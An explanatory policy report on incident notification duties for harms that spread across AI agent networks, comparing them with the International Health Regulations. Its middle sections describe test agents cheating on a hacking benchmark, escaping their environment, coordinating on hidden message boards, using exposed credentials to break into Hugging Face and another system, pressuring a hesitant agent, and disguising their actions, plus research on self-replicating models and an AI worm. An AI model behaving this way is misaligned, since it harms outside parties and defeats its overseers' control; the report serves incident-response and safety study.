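# Incident reporting and notification duties for harms that spread across AI agent networks

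## Agents, spreading failures and the parts of a notification duty

An incident notification duty requires a named party to tell a named recipient about a harmful event by a deadline. Doctors have such duties for certain infectious diseases, and companies have them for leaks of personal data. Legislators in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now written comparable duties for AI developers. Such a duty works most easily when an accident happens within one organisation that knows about it and can describe what went wrong. These conditions are harder to meet when AI agents act on one another's systems, because a failure can begin at one company and do its damage at another without either company seeing everything that happened.

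An agent is an AI model given tools and permissions so that it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and then plans the next. Its provider is the organisation that develops the model or agent and makes it available or runs it. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model or agent in its own work.

A traveller might ask an assistant agent to arrange a week by the sea in June. The assistant writes to a hotel's booking agent, which answers questions, holds rooms and updates a listing that travel companies' agents also read. The hotel is a deployer, and the software firm that supplies its agent is the provider. The assistant comes from a second provider, and the travel companies' agents come from others. These agents form an agent network, which is a set of agents, possibly run by different organisations, that can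 affect one another through messages or through shared tools, memory or data.

Suppose the booking agent misreads a builder's email about repainting the lobby and marks the hotel as closed for June. The travel companies' agents move their customers elsewhere and report the closure to a coach firm's agent, which cancels the airport transfers. The hotel sees a weak month, the travel companies see routine rebookings, and the coach firm sees cancellations with a plausible reason, so none of them has an obvious reason to contact the others.

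Networks this connected are still unusual. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, consulted companies about their use of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the middle of 2026 most of them ran productivity agents in-house or tightly restricted their customer-facing agents, and few connected agents to one another on purpose. But agents inside a firm can already interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and code. Consumers' own agents have also begun to use company services as customers, and households have no one whose job is to file incident reports.

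### Three kinds of harm and the traces they leave

A spreading failure, such as the hotel's false closure, passes from one agent or system to another and can cause further failures there. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give a costlier example, hypothetical but plausible, in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. The purchasing agent then orders materials at rush prices, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks, each acting correctly on the number it received.

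The trace of a spreading failure starts with the earliest wrong message, and later errors follow along the links between agents. An investigator who holds every log can trace the errors back to that message, but across companies nobody holds every log. Reid and colleagues (2026) call this a broken attribution chain. They propose that each organisation sign its own segment of the record, with a shared system of agent identities so that an investigator can join the segments.

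In a common-cause failure, the same fault appears in many places because they share a model, a component or a data source, without anything passing between them. Reid and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case in which five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model, encounter a new scam whose wording that model consistently misreads. All five let it through, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Investigators would find the connection in the list of components, which shows the model, version and data feed each agent uses, rather than in the message logs. A bank that runs such a system sees one missed scam. The provider of the base model, or someone who collects reports from many deployers, is much more likely to notice that the misses have a common origin.

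An interaction failure is harm caused by how agents respond to one another, even though each works as designed. One real example comes from German petrol stations, which used pricing software that predates today's language models. According to research that Reid and colleagues cite, margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three rivals in a local market had adopted the software, although the programs had no way to communicate with each other. Reid and colleagues also cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when a sell-off that trading algorithms contributed to briefly erased about $1 trillion of US share value.

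An inspector who examined any one of these programs might find nothing wrong with it. The evidence is in prices or volumes across a whole market, and few organisations can monitor a whole population of agents. A petrol station that earns more because of an interaction failure also has little reason to look for one.

The 2025 study lists six failure modes for organisations that control all their own agents, and most of them fit these kinds. The spreading failures are cascading reliability failures, in which agents accept an error and build on it, and conformity bias, in which agents endorse one another's mistake until it looks like a consensus. Monoculture collapse, the fraud example, is a common-cause failure. Mixed-motive dynamics produce interaction failures. For example, an inventory agent and a cash-flow agent disagree over purchase orders until the inventory agent starts splitting them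 into lots of $9,999, just under the approval limit. Deficient theory of mind, a failure to allow for what other agents know or will do, is also an interaction failure. In the study's example, one agent orders games consoles in bulk for an expected craze while another raises the price by 250%, and the consoles stay in the warehouse.

Communication failures between agents fit less neatly. For example, a power-grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A public-information agent takes this to mean that the substation has been repaired and tells residents to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. The damage spread through the agents' messages, although neither agent malfunctioned in any simple sense.

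Spreading and common-cause failures can look identical on the first day. If two companies see the same odd behaviour on the same afternoon, it may have passed between them or come from a model they share. Cutting the connection stops a spreading failure, but a common-cause failure requires the provider to fix or withdraw the model. An early notice that records both the affected agents' contacts and their components is therefore more useful than a confident diagnosis.

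### When a failure grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R: the average number of new cases that one case causes. For agents, a simple version is

R = contacts per affected agent × chance that a contact passes the failure on.

Suppose each affected agent deals with 20 others before anyone corrects it, and each contact has a 10% chance of passing the failure on. Each affected agent then passes the failure to an average of R = 20 × 0.10 = 2 others. After five generations of spread, the expected total, counting the first agent, is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. If R is 0.8 instead, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the expected total across all generations is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5.

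| Generation | New cases at R = 2 | Total at R = 2 | Expected new cases at R = 0.8 | Expected total at R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 0.51 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 0.41 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 32 | 63 | 0.33 | 3.69 |

A warning can lower either factor. If agents check a suspect message before acting on it, the chance per contact might fall from 10% to 4%, which makes R 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. Correcting an agent quickly reduces its number of contacts. If the 20 contacts are spread evenly over ten hours and someone corrects the agent after four, it has had only eight contacts, and at the original 10% chance R is again 0.8. A warning can therefore turn a growing failure into a shrinking one even if it is imperfect or doesn't reach everyone.

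R is an average, so a source can easily misread a single case. If the first agent has 20 contacts and a 10% chance of passing the failure to each, the chance that it passes the failure to none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Roughly one failure in eight would therefore stop at the first agent, even under conditions that allow an outbreak. The formula also assumes that every contact is an agent the failure hasn't yet reached, which overstates growth once the failure has spread through a small network. In addition, one bad entry in a shared listing like the hotel's can reach hundreds of readers, while a private message reaches one.

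Nobody has good measurements of R for real agent networks. The closest is an experiment from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, prompted partly by the July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's test systems into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contact, when a recipient sees an unsafe plan, from adoption, when it follows the plan. The failure grows only if contact and adoption together happen faster than correction. The researchers tested adoption in 20 scenarios on four models. Agents took harmful actions 0–5% of the time on normal tasks, and 40–95% of the time when the researchers inserted a half-finished piece of unsafe work into an agent's history and told it to continue.

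If the 40% figure held for ordinary messages between agents, three contacts would push R above 1. It may well not hold, since work in an agent's own history probably influences it more than a message from an unknown agent. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a cascade, but their result does mean that an agent's good record on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave after exposure.

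### Software that copies itself

In the examples so far, a mistake spreads between agents that stay where they are. If an agent can also copy itself onto other machines, switching off the original no longer ends the incident, and the people who need a warning include computer owners who have never dealt with the provider.

In 2024 and early 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tested their own models on separate parts of self-replication and reported that the models could do only a few of them. A test of the whole process followed in March 2025. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each to produce a running, separate copy of themselves on a test device. Eleven succeeded. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, mostly used open models from 2024, which later models have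 long since overtaken. In the main trials, the researchers told the systems to replicate and gave them access to a device, although in a separate scenario some systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction. The tests show that some systems could copy themselves, but provide very little evidence about whether they could enter a stranger's machine or stay there unnoticed.

That may explain why the UK's AI Security Institute reached a more cautious conclusion with RepliBench, its own set of replication tasks. The seven frontier models tested could not yet do every component, and they struggled most with copying themselves onto computers and keeping access afterwards. But Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* covers a 2026 study in which the success rate for end-to-end replication rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's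 frontier models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

In June 2026 a team from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere reported a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. The worm used a freely available AI model to work out a new approach for each machine. Wright (2026) reports in *'A Fundamentally New Threat'* that it took about five days to reach half of the test network, slower than older worms. Wright contrasts it with WannaCry, which hit hundreds of thousands of devices in 2017 through a single flaw that one patch fixed. A notice that names one flaw would help much less against a worm that adapts to each machine.

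Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, stresses that the researchers kept the worm in a sealed environment and withheld key details. They had also stocked the network with common corporate security weaknesses. The prototype proves that adaptive spread is possible with public models, but we can learn little from the five days about how fast the worm would spread through a company whose security staff were responding to it.

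*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic report from October 2026, examines whether such software would need a data centre. Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters, small by current standards, could do many of the individual steps of self-replication on cheap household devices but made mistakes when combining them. A larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence and reached all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match it by the end of 2026.

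Nolan also reports objections from Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating-system project Rocky Linux: the researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs were instructed to spread, and the target machines required no login. These are fair reasons not to read the trials as a forecast of an outbreak. They are weaker objections to the narrower finding that an open model can complete the process once entry is easy, and many household devices have poor security.

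A November paper, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), looks at a different ability, writing a program that replicates. Five of nine flagship models wrote one whose copies could also copy themselves, as did two of seven mid-sized open models. None of the 18 smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers did.

None of this work followed a copy across networks that other people own and defend, so R outside the laboratory remains unknown. The tests do suggest how fast copies might spread. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days, which is slow enough for a warning to help. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that internet providers could spot the large files passing between devices that do not normally communicate. But if the number of copies doubles every two days, a warning that takes ten days arrives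 after a 32-fold increase.

### Seven parts of a notification duty

Anyone writing a notification duty, whether for measles or software, has to settle seven questions. The table applies them to the case of the hotel that its own agent wrongly closed.

| Part | What the rule settles | Choices in the hotel case |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Which organisation owes the notice | The hotel, the firm that provides its agent, or the coach company that lost business |
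| Threshold | What turns an observation into something notifiable | Any false entry that other agents read, or only losses above a set sum |
| Deadline and clock | How long the reporter has, and from what moment | 24 hours from the false entry, from the first complaint, or from finding the cause |
| Recipient | Who must receive the notice | A regulator, or the operator of the shared listing |
| Onward warning | Who tells others at risk | The recipient or the hotel alerts every company whose agents read the listing |
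| Contents | Which facts the notice must hold | Time of the entry, model and version, known readers |
| Protection or penalty | What a reporter risks by speaking or by keeping silent | Whether travel companies can use the notice in a lawsuit; a fine for concealment |

It is hard to decide who should have to report. The source provider (the provider whose model or agent started the failure) is best placed to explain it, but an affected party (anyone whose systems, data or users the failure reached) often notices it first. If only the source provider has to report, the report may come late, because that provider may be the last to know. Requiring everyone to report can overwhelm the recipient with duplicates.

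Thresholds based on damage are especially likely to miss the early stage of a failure that spreads. In the R = 2 example, only one agent is affected at the start, and there may be no loss worth mentioning. A rule can instead cover near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not, or failures that can pass to other agents. Both options produce more false alarms.

When the clock starts can matter more than how long the deadline is. If a 24-hour limit starts only once the reporter has established the cause, the investigation before it can take weeks. Suppose each generation in the example takes a day. Seven agents are already affected if the notice goes out after two days, and 63 if it goes out after five.

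Even a prompt and accurate notice to a regulator does not stop harm from spreading unless someone works out who else is exposed and warns them. A body that receives reports and does this is called a coordinator. Its warnings can be confidential. Publication, called disclosure to distinguish it from notification, may come much later or not at all, particularly where the details would help an attacker.

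How much the coordinator can help then depends on what the notice contains. An incident involving a chain of messages calls for different facts from one involving a shared model version or an odd movement in market prices, and a form with a single box for "cause" encourages reporters to guess. Reporters will also write less, and report later, if anything they write can be used against them in a lawsuit. Legal protection for the notice can ease that fear without excusing the failure it describes. A company that expects to go undetected may still prefer to stay silent, which is the argument for penalizing companies that don't report.

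## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's test systems into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of problems in which a model must attack a piece of software, and they went to Hugging Face looking for ways to cheat. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. OpenAI had switched off several safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities.

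OpenAI was the source provider and Hugging Face the main affected party. The two companies took another week after the intrusion ended to work out that the incident connected them. Both have since published dated accounts, so the path of each warning is unusually well documented. But the dates for events inside OpenAI come almost entirely from OpenAI. The outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), did not cover how OpenAI ran its own investigation.

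### Warnings inside OpenAI

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Artifactory is a service made by the software company JFrog, and OpenAI hosted it internally to supply agents with software packages. Other agents started finding such notes the next day and adding their own, although OpenAI had meant these agents to work in isolation.

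Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The same day, agents in a training run used other people's exposed access tokens to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that these writes led to the July intrusion, and it is unclear whether the internal team saw them. But notifying Hugging Face then would have given it more than six weeks' warning that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' accounts.

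The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this as one of several signals that the company missed or failed to act on.

The agents kept going until they overloaded Artifactory on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and, on 6 July, told JFrog about a flaw that the agents had found. This was OpenAI's only notice to another company before the intrusion. Security teams have long reported flaws to vendors, but they have no established practice for reporting agents that organise among themselves.

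OpenAI thought it had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers the company's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May, so they were treating the incident as a case of compromised software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had built a new board. Deleting the old messages did not remove what the research model had learned, because it had gone through training while the earlier board existed.

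On 9 July, agents took control of a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The next day they found and checked exposed Hugging Face credentials, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's production systems.

### Two investigations of one intrusion

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement before publishing its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The disclosure attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not identify the model the agents used. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and promised to contact affected parties directly.

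Not knowing the source made it harder for Hugging Face to analyse the attack. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it switched to an open model on its own computers. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users after identifying itself as the source.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that the intrusion had come from OpenAI's systems. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name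 of an OpenAI server.

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* identifies this exchange as when OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and a routine request to cancel credentials led them to combine it. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

Press accounts differ slightly on when OpenAI realised its agent was responsible. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the company noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two of Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI realised after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. OpenAI said that Reuters' reporting contained inaccuracies but didn't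 specify them. OpenAI's later timeline is compatible with both accounts.

The table counts the days from each event to OpenAI's direct notice and to its public disclosure.

| Event | Date | Days to direct notice (20 July) | Days to public disclosure (21 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message between agents | 12 May | 69 | 70 |
| Internal team notices messaging and internet access | About 26 May | 55 | 56 |
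| First monitoring alert; test continues | 27 June | 23 | 24 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident | 5 July | 15 | 16 |
| First July break-in outside OpenAI, at the Modal customer | 9 July | 11 | 12 |
| Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 9 | 10 |
| Hugging Face discloses, source unknown | 16 July | 4 | 5 |
| Alert that leads OpenAI to the intrusion | 19 July | 1 | 2 |

OpenAI's disclosure came 70 days after the first message. For the first 14 days, nobody at the company seems to have noticed the messages. For the next 54, some employees had seen warning signs, but the company had not connected them to harm outside OpenAI. It got the right alert on 19 July and went public two days later.

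Poor internal communication explains at most part of the 54 days. What the team saw in May was much less serious than what happened in July, and the break-ins from 9 July onward were new events that OpenAI had to detect separately. It failed to do so for ten days. But the people who responded on 5 July would have had a better chance of recognising the danger if they had known what their colleagues saw in May.

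A notification deadline that started when OpenAI recognised its role would have changed very little, because the company gave notice that day. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June if it started with the first alert, or on 8 July if it started when OpenAI opened its security incident. Both dates fall before the break-in at the Modal customer, but Hugging Face was not yet an obvious recipient, so the notice would probably have had to go to a coordinator or a regulator. California's incident-reporting law did not require a report, because it covers loss of control of a model only where someone is killed or injured.

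OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It plans to define which agent behaviours staff must escalate and who decides whether to notify affected parties. Better rules may not be enough if leaders disregard the concerns that staff escalate. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, a public record of the case, includes a New York Times report that top executives had ignored two employees who raised security concerns months earlier.

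### The other affected parties

OpenAI's first public statement named Hugging Face as the only outside victim. A week later, on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the intrusion, and a few more accounts in separate tests. The agents had used one of the four as a relay for the attack and another for storage, and had only read data from the other two. OpenAI did not name any of the services.

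Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported for Reuters on 28 July that agents had broken into a system run by one of Modal's customers, and a source told them that Modal was one of the four services. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had named Modal in its account (Fortune, 2026). Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the break-in in a statement to Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). He said the weakness was in the customer's own code and that Modal's platform was intact.

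The customer's system belonged to CyberGym, a project related to the test that the agents were taking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the connection, citing an unnamed source, and OpenAI's August report confirmed it. The project seems to have been affected twice, since Hugging Face found that the only customer material the agents accessed on its platform was a set of ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions. OpenAI's account of the third parties gives no date for any notice to the customer, so the customer may or may not have received a private warning before the press reports.

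| Party | How the failure reached it | How it learned, according to public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents entered its internal research systems | Alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |
| JFrog | Agents found flaws in its product | From OpenAI, starting on 6 July |
| Hugging Face | Intrusion on 11–13 July | Its own monitoring; OpenAI identified the source on 20 July |
| Modal's customer, CyberGym | Agents used its system as a relay; private test solutions on Hugging Face | No date published; press reports from 28 July |
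| Modal | Hosted the customer's system; its own platform was intact | Not stated; it confirmed the event on 28 July |
| Account holder at a storage service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1" | Agents stored files in the account on 9–13 July | No date published; OpenAI found the account after the 19 July alert |
| Account holders at two other services | Agents read data | On 28 July, OpenAI said it was notifying service owners |
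| Hugging Face users with exposed credentials | Agents used their accounts | Hugging Face's general advice of 16 July; no individual notices published |

OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the services, but the agents may have used accounts that belonged to other people. Those account holders would depend on the services to pass the warning on. Nobody has published a record of whether each service did.

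Outsiders at first lacked even basic facts. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that three days after OpenAI's disclosure, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Hugging Face gave the dates on 27 July in a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) found OpenAI's seven-bullet update of 28 July thin compared with the 23-page timeline. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after its first disclosure. Some of that time went into checking events across more than a thousand agents, which is a good reason to separate an early warning from a complete explanation.

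The list kept growing after the full report. On 7 September, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described another message board, which OpenAI had known about for weeks but not disclosed. Two days later, the US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that the agents' campaign had been more extensive than the company had previously disclosed. On 25 September, researchers at Parse, a start-up, published their own reconstruction of the attack from traces the agents had left online, and found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened web links during it. OpenAI replied that this matched activity it was already investigating.

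### How the failure passed between agents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

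The July board began with one agent asking for help on an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and exchanged over a thousand messages. They shared methods for cheating, handed out assignments and built on one another's results. One agent acted as an organiser. Of 30 agents that METR's team sampled at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the organiser. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then active on the board were taking part in the attack.

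The agents passed on goals as well as information. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials for the group. In one case, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

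The incident was a spreading failure because an agent that read the board could take on a harmful goal, act on it and post something that drew in the next agent. The board had the same effect as the shared listing in the hotel example.

About 58% of the agents that used the board (700 out of 1,200) went on to join the attack. This figure is probably higher than the chance that a contact passes the failure on, which Wu and colleagues had measured only in artificial scenarios. The count of 1,200 excludes any agents that saw the board and ignored it. Many agents also had repeated contact with the board over several days, whereas the formula for R uses the chance per contact.

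Many agents also had the same reason to cheat before any message reached them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and some of these were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Closing the board would have stopped the agents from combining their efforts, but they would still have been trained to be persistent and given tasks they probably couldn't solve.

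As far as anyone knows, the goal spread only among OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face and the Modal customer were broken into, but there is no sign that any agents of their own adopted the goal. The case is therefore good evidence about spread within one provider and harm to other companies, but weaker evidence about failures that spread from one company's agents to another's.

METR acknowledges limits to its review. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could remove confidential information, although METR reports no important removals beyond those it marked. There was so much material that the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They also found that agents had disguised some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI responds that none of the attempts it observed altered the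 logs its monitors use. An investigator with only an agent's transcript and no independent logs would be in a weaker position.

### Incidents in other companies' tests

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Two outside testers reported similar problems. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at the UK's AI Security Institute and at Irregular, a security company that tests AI models.

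The UK institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in a cyber evaluation that began on 25 July, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by models from another lab. A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the other model in the tests as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them explicitly what they could use it for. Its monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. They told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August. Unlike at OpenAI, most of the delay came after detection.

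Irregular, the tester, notified OpenAI on 29 July. It had accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, and an OpenAI model attacked the real one. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other labs' models in the same environment. This makes it a common-cause failure, in which one faulty setup affected several providers, and Irregular was the only organisation that had dealings with all of them.

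In one of its two actions in the UK tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that the other lab's agent had left in public view. Nothing serious came of it, but it is a small real example of one provider's agent acting on something another provider's agent left behind. The institute could connect the two agents' actions because it was running both models. If each lab had tested its model separately, OpenAI would probably have seen a token of unknown origin, and the other lab might never have learned that anyone had used it.

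## How the International Health Regulations make states report outbreaks

When a disease crosses a border, nobody can see both sides the way the UK institute could. A hospital in one country sees a few unexplained deaths, a clinic in another treats a sick traveller, and neither knows what the other has found. Under the International Health Regulations, nearly every state has agreed to send such observations to the World Health Organization (WHO), which acts as the coordinator. The regulations are legally binding, but WHO cannot fine a state that breaks them.

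Older versions of the Regulations covered only a short list of diseases. SARS, a new and deadly respiratory infection that spread to several continents in 2003, was not on the list. States therefore rewrote the Regulations in 2005 to cover any event that might spread disease internationally, whatever its cause. They amended the text again in 2024, and this section describes the amended version.

### From a clinic to WHO

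Each state designates a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point gathers information from hospitals, laboratories, ports and other ministries, and sends the state's notifications to WHO. Many focal points have had little power over the ministries they depend on, so the 2024 amendments, which took effect in September 2025, also require each state to have a National IHR Authority that coordinates the work across government.

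Local health workers must watch for illness or death above the level expected for the time and place, and report it immediately. Once an urgent report reaches the national level, officials have 48 hours to assess it. If the event is notifiable, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The two limits total 72 hours, but the 72 hours start only when national officials hear of the event, so an outbreak that no doctor recognises for two months breaks neither deadline.

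The first notice can be incomplete. The state must then send laboratory results and whatever it learns about the source, the number of cases and deaths, and the conditions that affect spread. It must also report the measures it has taken and any help it needs.

States must also report signs of outbreaks in other countries. A state that finds an infected traveller, a contaminated shipment or a disease-carrying insect from abroad must, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours. An affected state can therefore alert WHO even if the country where the outbreak began has not noticed it or prefers not to report it.

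### The Annex 2 test

Officials use a flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations to decide what to notify. The 2005 version, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, starts with four diseases for which a state must notify even a single case: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. WHO defines what counts as a case.

Officials must always assess a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola. They must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including one whose cause they don't know. The assessment consists of four questions:

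1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

An event is notifiable if officials answer yes to at least two of the four questions in Annex 2. Otherwise, they don't notify for now but reassess when they learn more. The 2024 amendments revised Annex 2 but kept this threshold.

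In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues gave focal points around the world a set of fictitious cases. One was an outbreak of pneumonia with symptoms like those of SARS, in which some of the health workers treating the patients had died. A single laboratory-confirmed case of SARS would be enough to require notification. Without a diagnosis, officials have to answer the regulations' questions to decide whether to notify the WHO.

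| Question | Answer | How far officials agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes: health workers are dying | Little dispute |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes: the illness resembles SARS | Little dispute |
| Risk of international spread? | Uncertain | Fewer than 60% gave the same answer |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Uncertain | Answers varied, perhaps because politics affects the risk |

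The first two answers are enough to require the state to notify within 24 hours, even if it doesn't know the cause and hasn't settled the argument about spread. This is the test's main strength for a new disease, because good evidence of spread is often available only after the disease has spread.

The result is less clear for another of the fictitious cases, a local outbreak of *Klebsiella* bacteria that resist every available antibiotic. Most officials called it serious, so the decision depended on whether it was unexpected, and officials and experts disagreed. Antibiotic resistance has been rising for years, which made the outbreak predictable in one sense, but resistance to every drug was still rare.

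### How reliably officials apply it

Between November 2009 and January 2010, Haustein's team received answers from 142 of the 193 focal points they invited. Each focal point judged ten short cases. Seven public health experts judged the same cases separately, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

The typical focal point correctly classified four of the five events that the experts considered notifiable, but only two of the four that they considered not notifiable. The focal points also agreed more with each other on the six events that most of them would have notified (a median of 80%) than on the other four (55%).

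About 64% of focal points broke the rule at least once, for example by deciding not to notify WHO of an event they had found to meet two criteria. This seems to have done little harm, because officials were using their judgement to correct a test that leads to too many notifications. According to Haustein and colleagues, if focal points had strictly followed their own answers, their typical score on the non-notifiable events would have fallen from two out of four to one, and their detection of notifiable events would not have improved significantly.

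Nine cases are too few to measure accuracy well. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used 175 past events. An investigator applied Annex 2 to each event using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged, with hindsight, whether the event had been of international concern.

| | Of international concern | Not of international concern | Total |
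|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 2 requires a notice | 44 | 80 | 124 |
| Annex 2 requires no notice | 2 | 49 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 129 | 175 |

The test caught 44 of the 46 important events, or about 96%. It also flagged 80 of the 129 others, so nearly two thirds of the notices would have been false alarms. The real proportion of false alarms is probably lower, because officials would not run obviously minor events through the flowchart. Expert opinion is also an imperfect standard for judging the test.

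Most of the false alarms came from the first two questions, on seriousness and unusualness. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later view half the time on seriousness, 58% of the time on unusualness, 81% on international spread and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. Edelstein and colleagues suggest tightening the first two questions if false alarms become a problem. But those two questions made the pneumonia outbreak notifiable while its spread was still in doubt, so tightening them could delay the most important notices.

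False alarms are a small burden as long as states send few notices. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* counts 24 events that the United States reported by December 2011, half of them linked to influenza. Two false alarms for every useful warning would be manageable at that rate, but might not be if a country reported hundreds of events a month.

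### Consultation, rumours and verification

A state that cannot answer the four questions, or answers yes to only one, can still consult WHO. WHO's *IHR brief 2* describes this consultation as a confidential dialogue, much like the one that follows a notification. Consulting gives a worried official an option besides declaring a possible international emergency or staying silent.

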